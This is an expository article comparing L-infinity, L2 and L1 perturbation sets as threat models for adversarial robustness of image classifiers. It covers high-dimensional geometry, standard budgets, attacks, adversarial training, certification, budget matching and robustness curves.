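# The L-infinity cube as a threat model for image classifiers, compared with L1 and L2 balls

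## Images as points and allowed changes as shapes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". Researchers usually measure its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. A harder test measures adversarial robustness, which is how well the classifier labels pictures that someone has altered slightly to make it answer wrongly. Researchers must first decide which alterations count. Most published tests let every number in the picture change by up to a fixed amount, all at once, so the allowed pictures form a cube around the original.

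A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, has images 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so each one is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, treat each such list as a point in a space with one axis per number. An image of two grey pixels, with one number each, would be a point in a plane, and an image of three would be a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. Distance is calculated the same way with 3,072 axes. Altering an image moves its point, and the perturbation,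 written $\delta$, is the list of differences between the new numbers and the old.

A very short move can change the label a classifier gives an image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard or impossible to see. They called the results adversarial examples. A classifier's accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. In one comparison on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified 51 percent of them correctly. Changes found by search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, left none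 correct.

### Robust accuracy

Without some limit the attacker's task is trivial, since anyone who may change everything can swap the frog for a truck. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the limit into the definition. They attached to each image a set of allowed perturbations, and that set stands for the attacker's power. Call the perturbation set $\Delta$. A classifier $f$ is robust on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if $f(x+\delta)=y$ for every $\delta$ in $\Delta$, and its robust accuracy over $n$ test images is

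$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,\}.$$

The words "for every" make this a worst-case criterion. If even one perturbation in the set fools the classifier, the image counts as an error. Any sensible set includes the zero perturbation, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

The definition makes sense only if the true label stays the same throughout the set. Otherwise the test would penalize a classifier for correctly changing its answer when the picture shows something else. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, states this condition explicitly and takes its limits from earlier work, where they were meant to satisfy it.

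A threat model includes the attacker's goal and knowledge as well as the perturbation set. On RobustBench, the attacker knows the classifier completely and succeeds with any wrong label. An attacker who must fool a face-recognition gate without seeing its code falls under a different threat model, even if the allowed changes are the same.

### Three ways to measure a change

Most perturbation sets in use rest on a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of changes into one size. Three norms dominate:

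$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, as given by the Pythagorean theorem. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change.

Take a grey image of four pixels with values (0.30, 0.60, 0.50, 0.80), and suppose an attacker turns it into (0.32, 0.56, 0.54, 0.80). The perturbation is (0.02, −0.04, 0.04, 0). Its L1 norm is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10. Its L2 norm is the square root of 0.0004 + 0.0016 + 0.0016, which is 0.06. Its L-infinity norm is 0.04. Two other perturbations with the same L1 norm show how far the measures can part company:

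| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, −0.04, 0.04, 0) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| (0.10, 0, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

When a change affects only one pixel value, its L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are equal. As the change spreads over more values, the L2 norm falls below the L1 norm, and the L-infinity norm falls further. A limit on L-infinity therefore allows small changes to every value, while a limit on L1 leaves comparatively more room for large changes to a few values.

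### The shapes in two and three dimensions

A norm's unit ball is the set of all perturbations whose size under that norm is at most 1, and it is called a ball even if it is not round. For a two-pixel image, the balls lie in a plane, with the change to one pixel on the horizontal axis and the change to the other on the vertical axis.

For two pixels and a radius of 1, the L2 ball is a disc, which extends equally in every direction. The L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, because each pixel can change by anything from −1 to 1 regardless of the other. The L1 ball is a diamond, a square standing on its corner, because the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most 1. The diamond lies inside the disc, and the disc lies inside the square. All three meet at the diamond's four corners, where one pixel changes by the full amount and the other doesn't change. The square's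 corners are on the diagonals, where both pixels change by the full amount.

With three pixels, the disc becomes a ball, the square a cube, and the diamond an octahedron, which looks like two pyramids glued base to base. In two dimensions the diamond is just a smaller square turned by 45 degrees, but in three dimensions the L1 and L-infinity balls have different shapes. The octahedron has six corners and eight triangular faces, while the cube has eight corners and six square faces. This difference grows enormously as dimensions are added. In image space the L-infinity ball is a hypercube, also called a Chebyshev ball, and the L1 ball is a cross-polytope.

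Corners matter because attacks tend to end up at or near them. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, describe L1 perturbations as very sparse, leaving most of the image untouched, as expected from a shape with its corners on the axes. But this sparsity is mostly not necessary for the attacks to succeed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 limit and added a cap on how far any single value could move. Over 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained classifier, caps of 32/255 or tighter preserved a median of 97 percent of the attacks' success, while the largest single change typically shrank by 80 percent. Evidently, many damaging perturbations lie away from the diamond's corners, although the attacks do not find them without a cap. The effect of a cap varied more on adversarially trained classifiers.

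### The usual budgets

A real test scales the unit ball down or up to a chosen radius, the budget, written $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. They look wildly different because the norms add things up differently. The fraction 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image file, which allows 256 levels per value, and in those units the budgets are easier to compare:

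| Norm | Budget on CIFAR-10 | If all 3,072 values move equally | If one value moves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 8 levels each | 8 levels |
| L2 | 0.5 | about 2.3 levels each | about 127 levels, half the range |
| L1 | 12 | about 1 level each | the whole range, with budget left for eleven more |

For ImageNet the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255, half as much per value over 49 times as many values.

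These figures are conventions, and some are more settled than others. *RAMP* (2024), a method for training against several norms together, uses all three CIFAR-10 budgets as "standard values", and on ImageNet it uses 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1. *S2O* (2026) keeps 12 for L1 on CIFAR-10 but tests L2 at 0.5 with L-infinity at 2/255 in one setting, and L2 at 1.5 with L-infinity at 8/255 in another. Two robust accuracies reported for the L2 norm may therefore refer to balls of quite different sizes.

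Most published work has focused on the cube. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's norm-based leaderboards, with 166 on L-infinity tracks and 20 on the single L2 track. There is no L1 track. The strongest CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity labels 93.6 percent of unaltered test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent, so changes of at most eight levels can still make it misclassify roughly one in five of the images it gets right.

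### Attacks, training and proofs

Researchers obtain a figure like 75.28 percent by searching the set of allowed images, because the set is too large to check in full. Around a CIFAR-10 image with no values near black or white, the cube of radius 8/255 contains $17^{3072}$ distinct 8-bit images, a number with about 3,780 digits. The standard search tool is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

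AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two follow the classifier's gradients to raise its error while staying inside the set, one looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, and one uses only the classifier's outputs. AutoAttack adjusts its own step sizes, which avoids a problem in earlier evaluations, where defences could look strong merely because their designers had tuned the attack badly. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences. *Mind the Box* added the L1 version a year later, after the same two researchers had shown that earlier L1 attacks searched only part of the allowed set and so made defences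 look more robust than they were.

Adversarial training brings the search into the making of the classifier: at each step an attack alters the training images to raise the current network's error, and the training procedure then adjusts the network to label the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as two nested problems, with the attacker maximising the loss $L$ inside the set and the trainer choosing the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the result:

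$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Certification replaces the search with a proof by computing bounds on the classifier's scores that hold over the entire perturbation set. If the correct class still has the highest score under the least favourable bounds, no perturbation in the set can change the answer. The bounds usually include scores that no image in the set would produce, so a verifier may fail to certify an image even when no perturbation in the set would change its classification. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that adversarially trained networks are generally hard to certify, while networks trained to be easy to verify often lose accuracy on unperturbed images.

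Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is the figure leaderboards list, and proofs give a lower bound. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, AutoAttack breaks 30 of those, and a verifier certifies 45. The robust accuracy is then at least 45 percent and at most 60 percent, since a better attack might break more.

### The choice of set

Attacks and proofs take the perturbation set as given, so improving them makes results about the cube more exact but doesn't show whether the cube is the right set to study. Mądry and colleagues chose the L-infinity ball as a natural starting point and, in the same passage, called for fuller notions of perceptual similarity. Nine years later, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) still describes the norm ball as "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

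There are four proposed ways to choose the perturbation sets for an evaluation. One is to keep the cube, on the grounds that a classifier has failed an elementary test if it fails when no value moves by more than a few levels, and that a simple fixed set makes results comparable. Another is to test several norms and let the attacker pick whichever ball works best on each image, since a classifier that resists one shape may not resist another. A third is to replace pixel arithmetic with a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, computed from a neural network's internal activations. The fourth is to consider what a real adversary could do to the image and would gain by it, whether or not the change is small in any norm.

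## How the three shapes differ in thousands of dimensions

For a two-pixel image, the L-infinity, L2 and L1 balls are a square, a disc and a diamond. These shapes are a misleading guide to photographs because much of what they show is true only in two dimensions. In two dimensions, the diamond fills half of the square around it, and the disc fills more than three quarters. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the cube takes up practically none of its volume, and the cube has vastly more corners than the L1 ball.

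### Corners, faces and reach

At a corner of the cube, every coordinate is at its upper or lower limit, so the cube has $2^d$ corners in $d$ dimensions. It has only $2d$ flat faces, because each face fixes just one coordinate at a limit. The cross-polytope's counts are reversed. It has $2d$ corners, because each corner puts the whole budget on one coordinate, up or down, and $2^d$ flat faces, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs across the coordinates. The two shapes have the same counts in two dimensions but not in any higher dimension. Around a CIFAR-10 image, the cube has 6,144 faces, and the number of its corners has 925 digits.

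The cube and the L1 ball also extend farther in some directions than in others. In a cube with budget $\varepsilon$, the middle of a face is an L2 distance of $\varepsilon$ from the centre and a corner is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ away, which for CIFAR-10 is 55 times as far. In *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, Ball (1997) uses this ratio to warn that a cube resembles a round ball less and less as the dimension grows. The L1 ball, a cross-polytope, has the same ratio, but its corners lie along the axes, where the cube extends least. At the usual budgets, if all 3,072 values change equally, the cube reaches an L2 length of 1.74, against 0.5 for the L2 ball and 0.22 for the L1 ball. If only one value changes, the L1 ball reaches farthest and the cube least.

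One chain of inequalities covers all of these cases:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_2\le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The first two inequalities mean that at equal radius the cross-polytope lies inside the L2 ball and the L2 ball lies inside the cube, as in the plane. The last two give the radii at which the nesting reverses. An L2 ball of radius $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ contains the cube of radius $\varepsilon$, and a cross-polytope of radius $\varepsilon d$ contains both. Between these extremes, no shape contains another. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets fall in this range, so a guarantee for one of the three sets never covers all of another.

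Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, tested attacks in the same range on normally trained networks. None of the adversarial examples from their L1 attacks lay inside the L-infinity cube, and none from their L-infinity attacks lay inside the L1 ball.

### Where the volume is

The volumes of the three balls with radius $\varepsilon$ are

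$$V_\infty=(2\varepsilon)^d,\qquad V_2=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\,\varepsilon^d,\qquad V_1=\frac{(2\varepsilon)^d}{d!}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions; for even $d$, $\Gamma(d/2+1)$ is $(d/2)!$. The factorial in $V_1$ comes from cutting the cross-polytope into $2^d$ equal pieces, one for each pattern of signs. Each piece is a pyramid whose base is the same kind of piece one dimension down, and the volume of a $d$-dimensional pyramid is $1/d$ times its base times its height. Repeating this step for each lower dimension gives the factor $1/d!$.

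Dividing by the cube's volume gives the share of the cube that each of the other two fills at equal radius:

| Dimensions | L2 ball | Cross-polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.00000028 |
| 100 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

The L2 ball in this table is the largest that fits inside the cube, and it touches every face. *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* (American Scientist, 2011) explains that the ball still fills so little of the cube because it doesn't reach into the corners, and a cube in 100 dimensions has 200 faces but $2^{100}$ corners.

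A typical point of the cube is about as far from the nearest corner as from the original image, so the mathematicians' common saying that the cube's volume lies in its corners is only loosely true. If each coordinate of a point is drawn uniformly from between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the average squared coordinate is $\varepsilon^2/3$, so the point's L2 distance from the original image is close to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that distance is 1.00, and almost all points are within 3 percent of it because the squared distance is a sum of thousands of independent terms. By the same arithmetic, the nearest corner is also about 1.00 away.

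It is also well outside the usual L2 and L1 balls. Its L2 length is twice the usual budget of 0.5, and its L1 length of about 48 is four times the usual budget of 12. A corner of the cube is even further out, with an L2 length of 1.74 and an L1 length of 96.4.

Someone who wants to compare the norms on equal terms might enlarge the L2 ball until it has the cube's volume. Setting $V_2$ equal to the volume of a cube with radius $\varepsilon$ and applying Stirling's approximation for factorials gives the radius

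$$r\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}}\,\varepsilon\sqrt d\approx 0.48\,\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the L2 ball with the same volume as the cube has a radius of about 0.84. The two sets hardly overlap, because nearly all of the cube's volume lies at an L2 distance of about 1.00 from the centre. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, less than one part in $10^{25}$ of the cube is inside the ball. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) proves that the overlap shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, and argues that a defence against one set therefore cannot offer good protection against the other.

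They tested the argument on CIFAR-10 with budgets of roughly equal volume, 0.03 for L-infinity and 0.8 for L2. Their attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed set after each one. It produced perturbations inside the cube with an average L2 length of 1.4 on an undefended network and 1.64 on one trained against L2 attacks. The cube's corners are 1.71 from its center, so these perturbations were much closer to the corners than random points in the cube are. None of them were inside the L2 ball, and none of the L2 attack's perturbations were inside the cube.

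The accuracies that Araujo and colleagues measured fit the volume argument less well. Under the L2 attack, the undefended network classified nothing correctly, a network trained only against the cube kept 37 percent accuracy, and one trained against the L2 ball kept 52 percent. Training against the cube therefore gave most of the protection of training against the L2 ball, although the two sets share almost no volume. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that fools the network. On the undefended network, 70 percent of the examples it found were inside both the cube and the L2 ball. Because adversarial examples are unevenly distributed within a ball, the fraction of volume two balls share is a poor estimate of how many weaknesses they share.

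Volume is also extremely sensitive to radius in so many dimensions. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is about 59 percent of the equal-volume radius, but a ball of radius 0.5 has less than one part in $10^{696}$ of the cube's volume.

### The strongest attack on a linear classifier

How far an attacker gets depends on how the classifier reacts to each pixel value. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total:

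$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b .$$

A perturbation changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score as much as possible. To lower it instead, the attacker would flip the sign of every $\delta_i$.

Within the cube, each coordinate can change by up to $\varepsilon$, regardless of how much the others change. The attacker moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights.

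Within the L2 ball, the attacker can move the input up to a distance $\varepsilon$ in any direction. The score rises fastest along the weight vector $w$, so the best perturbation is $\varepsilon w/\|w\|_2$, which raises the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

Within the cross-polytope, the absolute changes to all coordinates can sum to at most $\varepsilon$, and each unit of change to coordinate $i$ can raise the score by $|w_i|$. The attacker raises the score most by changing only the coordinate with the largest $|w_i|$, for a gain of $\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty$.

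A classifier of four values with weights (4, −2, 2, 1) makes the difference concrete. With a budget of 0.1 in every norm, the best attacks are:

| Ball | Best perturbation | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| L2 | (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | 0.5 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

In each case the gain is the budget times the dual norm of the weights. L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. For a general exponent $p$, the dual exponent $q$ satisfies $1/p+1/q=1$, and Hölder's inequality guarantees that no perturbation within the budget gives a larger gain. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, use the same fact to find the smallest change that alters the label. Its $p$-norm is $|s(x)|/\|w\|_q$, the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the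 weights.

A deep network has no fixed weights of this kind, but over a short distance its loss behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Putting the gradient in place of $w$ turns the cube's best attack into the fast gradient sign method, a cheap attack that takes a single step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives one formula for the whole range from L2 to L-infinity. Written for a single step with gradient $g$, it is

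$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},$$

with each operation applied coordinate by coordinate. At $q=2$ this is the scaled gradient. As $p$ grows without limit, $q$ falls to 1, the exponent falls to zero, and only the sign is left. The sign has an awkward property: a coordinate whose gradient slips from just above zero to just below it swings from $+\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$. For every $q$ above 1 the perturbation changes smoothly instead.

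The dual norm also matters in training. According to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), training on a mixture of clean images and images attacked with a small budget amounts to penalising the dual norm of the gradient, which for the cube is the L1 norm. A network can lower this norm by shrinking the whole gradient, which helps against attacks in every norm, or by concentrating the gradient on fewer coordinates, which favours an L1 attacker.

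### Which ball is strongest at the usual budgets

Concentration can be made exact with a simple family of gradients. Let the gradient have L2 length 1 and spread it evenly over $k$ of the 3,072 coordinates, so that each of these has size $1/\sqrt k$ and the rest are zero. Its L1 norm is then $\sqrt k$ and its L-infinity norm is $1/\sqrt k$. The gains at the usual budgets are $12/\sqrt k$ for L1, 0.5 for L2 whatever $k$ is, and $(8/255)\sqrt k$ for the cube:

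| Coordinates $k$ | L1 at 12 | L2 at 0.5 | L-infinity at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 383 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 1.74 |

These figures ignore pixel limits. The 12 in the top row is impossible in practice because no pixel value can change by more than 1. The L1 and L-infinity gains are equal when $k$ is 12 divided by 8/255, or 382.5. The L1 ball gives the strongest attack when the gradient is concentrated in fewer coordinates than that, and the cube does when it is spread over more. The L2 ball never gives the strongest attack. It ranks second when $k$ is below 254 or above 576, and last in between.

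The result holds even when the gradient is spread unevenly. For any list of weights, $\|w\|_2^2$ is at most $\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$, so the larger of the L1 and L-infinity gains is at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}\,\|w\|_2$. At the usual budgets the square root is 0.61, so an L2 attacker limited to 0.5 always gains less than at least one of the other two. Croce and Hein derived the exact threshold from the convex hull of the two balls, and for these budgets it is also 0.61. A linear classifier that withstands the usual L1 and L-infinity attacks on an image therefore withstands the usual L2 attack without further training.

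Something similar seems to hold for deep networks. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which a network already robust on the cube was briefly fine-tuned for several pairs of L-infinity and L1 budgets. The pairs ranged from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24, but the square root of the product of the two budgets was always about 0.62. The resulting networks had similar L2 robustness, as the linear rule would predict.

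No such rule is guaranteed for curved boundaries, and a boundary that is ideal for one norm can be bad for another. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives an example in which two classes lie on concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 1.3 in 3,072 dimensions, the best boundary against L2 attacks is a third sphere halfway between them, 0.15 from each. The best boundary against L-infinity attacks is the set of points that are equally far from both spheres in L-infinity distance.

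Above the inner sphere's north pole, that cube touches the pole with one face and the outer sphere with its far corners. By the Pythagorean theorem, its radius is 0.014. The boundary above the pole is therefore 0.014 from the inner class, and an L2 attacker who moves straight up needs less than a tenth of the distance that the round boundary would require. The boundary's distance from the inner class shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, so it is even smaller for larger images.

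### Matching the budgets

Each of these comparisons depends on the radii chosen. An evaluator who finds a network more vulnerable to L1 than to L-infinity attacks has compared two particular radii, and there are several ways to choose radii that "correspond". The table fixes the cube's radius at 8/255 and shows four ways of matching the other radii to it, for a linear classifier whose unit-length gradient is spread evenly over 383 coordinates. The cube's gain is 0.61 in every row.

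| Rule for matching | L2 budget | L1 budget | L2 gain | L1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal radius | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.0016 |
| Equal success on this classifier | 0.61 | 12.0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Equal volume | 0.84 | 35.5 | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| Reaching the cube's corners | 1.74 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 4.9 |

The cube looks by far the harshest of the three under the first rule and the mildest under the last, although the classifier hasn't changed. This happens because the rules change which set contains the others. At equal radius the cube contains the other two balls, so a perfect attacker can always do at least as well inside it. When the L1 and L2 balls are large enough to reach the cube's corners, both contain the cube, and the L1 ball also contains the L2 ball.

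Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used corner matching to set budgets for attacks on networks that play Atari games. Each input was four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. An L-infinity budget of 0.001 is less than one brightness level, yet in many cases it at least halved the score. The matching L1 budget is 28.2, enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white, and in Pong the L1 attack added a fake ball below the real one. L1 attacks did the most damage at the same $\varepsilon$. Because the matched L1 ball contains both the L2 ball and the cube, a perfect L1 attack would do at least as much damage as the other two on any network.

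In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) discussed whether the cube or the L2 ball is better at keeping handwritten 3s apart from 7s. They objected to comparing the cube with an L2 ball that reaches its corners. The cube is a tiny part of that ball, so finding troublesome images in the ball but not in the cube proves little. They thought comparing the two at equal radius was just as unfair in the other direction, and proposed equal volume.

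Matching the shapes by volume at least doesn't decide in advance which gives the strongest attack. With the budgets in the table, the L1 ball does if the gradient covers fewer than about 1,130 coordinates, and the cube does if it covers more. Fawzi and colleagues also constructed a case that favours L2, using faint pictures of a basketball, a football and an umbrella that differ from one another by at most 0.11 at any pixel. A cube of radius 0.11 around the basketball contains all three, while the L2 ball of equal volume contains only the basketball. They concluded that the right norm depends on the application. Equal volume is a weak basis for comparison because nothing about a classifier or a viewer depends on volume, and the Carlini–Wagner results show that attacks don't sample the volume evenly.

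The rule is also easy to misapply. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses the simpler conversion $\varepsilon_2=\sqrt{d/\pi}\,\varepsilon_\infty$, a slight overestimate, and reports that an L-infinity budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an L2 budget of 36/255. That figure is correct for $d=1{,}024$, the number of pixels. But each pixel has three colour values, so $d$ should be 3,072, which gives about 63/255 by the same formula and about 54/255 for the exact equal-volume radius.

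Matching by equal success means choosing budgets that do equal damage, which avoids arguments about geometry. Risse and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier with weights $w$, one fixed exchange rate works for every image. An L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as an L2 budget of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. In the example with $k$ coordinates, this L2 budget is $\varepsilon\sqrt k$, which ranges from equal radius when $k$ is 1 to corner matching when $k$ is 3,072. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 matches the usual cube for a classifier that relies on 254 coordinates. But the rate depends on the classifier, so budgets that are equally damaging to one classifier generally won't be equally damaging to another, and a benchmark needs the same budgets for both.

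### Robustness curves

An evaluator can report results for every budget instead of justifying a single one. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed plotting, for each budget, the share of test images that an attacker can get misclassified. The curve starts at the ordinary error rate, where the budget is zero, and never falls as the budget grows. Robust accuracy at any budget is 1 minus the curve's height there, so a leaderboard figure corresponds to a single point on the curve.

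For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the robustness curve along the budget axis, because the ratio between the distances to the boundary in any two norms is the same for every image. Göpfert and colleagues showed that this fails when the boundary bends. They placed images at various points along a parabolic boundary, each at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The L2 robustness curve jumps from zero to one at a single budget. The L1 and L-infinity curves climb in steps because the parabola runs at a different angle to the axes near each image, so rescaling the budget cannot turn the L2 curve into either of them.

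Curves can also cross, and then the choice of a single budget decides which classifier wins. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity attacks. The table gives the share of test images misclassified under attack for two of them, one adversarially trained and one trained with a loss designed to make robustness provable:

| L-infinity budget | Adversarial training | Provable-robustness loss |
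|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training ranked ahead at the smallest budget and far behind at the largest. Rankings also changed between norms. A network trained against L2 perturbations did better than one trained for all norms at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, but worse at an L2 budget of 0.1. Researchers commonly use both budgets. Of 22 adversarial robustness papers collected from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

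Plotting a classifier's error at every perturbation budget takes a lot of computation, because each image needs a search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Like any figure based on attacks, the measured curve may understate the true error. It also doesn't show what range of budgets matters, since every classifier should fail at a large enough budget.

Risse and colleagues measured the smallest distance between any two images with different labels in a set of 10,000 from CIFAR-10. It was 0.27 in L-infinity, 3.61 in L2 and 131 in L1. The usual budgets are about 12, 14 and 9 percent of these distances, so they are much better matched by this measure than by volume. The distances are only a loose guide to where a curve should stop, because an attacker isn't limited to images in the set, and a picture that people would put in a different class may be closer to the original than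 any of them.

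## The case for the cube as the standard test

The earliest argument for the cube is based on the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit file discards brightness differences smaller than one level. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel value has changed by less than the file or the camera can record.

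### From one brightness level to eight

This condition applies to each value separately, so it describes a cube. If a change of a third of a level is too small to record in one value, it is still too small when made to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every value multiplies the L2 length of the change by 55, but the file still doesn't store it.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a change of about this size can make a network fail. They changed the label GoogLeNet gave an ImageNet photograph by shifting each value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit file on the network's internal scale. A file can record a full step, but a very small difference in light can move a value from one level to the next, so two files that differ by one level everywhere may come from almost identical scenes. The precision argument therefore supports a budget of about 1/255.

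The usual budgets are much larger than the rounding error in an 8-bit file. At 8/255, each value may take any of 17 levels, and the file stores each level as a different number. Rounding could hide changes of eight levels only if the file used steps of 16 levels, which would leave 16 shades per colour instead of 256. For the ImageNet budget of 4/255, the equivalent is 32 shades. People can usually still recognise photographs with so few shades, but that reflects human perception rather than the precision of cameras or files.

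The gap is widest on MNIST, a set of grey 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 there, and later work often uses 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues justified 0.25 by noting that MNIST images are almost binary, since each pixel means either ink or no ink. If an image is purely black and white, rounding each pixel to black or white undoes any change smaller than 0.5. They added that people can easily read the altered digits. Fawzi and colleagues remarked that this approach bases its budget on image precision in theory but uses a larger one in practice.

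Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave a rationale that doesn't depend on the camera's precision. Evaluators know the labels of their test images but not those of the altered images, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. A norm ball lets them copy the original's label to every image nearby. For this purpose, the budget should be as large as possible without changing the class, even if people can see the alteration. Justifying a budget of 8/255 this way requires evidence that a frog remains a frog throughout the cube, which only human judgments can supply.

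### The 3, the 7 and the sports balls

If the aim is to copy labels safely, the best shape extends far from the original image without including images of another class. Goodfellow (2015), in *Adversarial Examples*, compared three perturbations of MNIST digits, each with an L2 length of 3.96. One changed the true class, one was random noise that left the class unchanged, and one produced an image of no digit. A length of 3.96 is small for an attack on MNIST, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a length of 7. An L2 ball large enough to include ordinary noise can therefore also include changes of class.

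Fawzi and colleagues describe the rest of Goodfellow's comparison, which used a 3 and a 7. Goodfellow capped the change to each pixel at 3.96 divided by the square root of 784, or 0.1414, so a perturbation can reach an L2 length of 3.96 only if every pixel changes by the full amount. Turning a 3 into a 7 means erasing some strokes and drawing others, which takes large changes to a limited number of pixels, and the cap rules those out. Goodfellow concluded that the cube, unlike the L2 ball, essentially prevents class changes.

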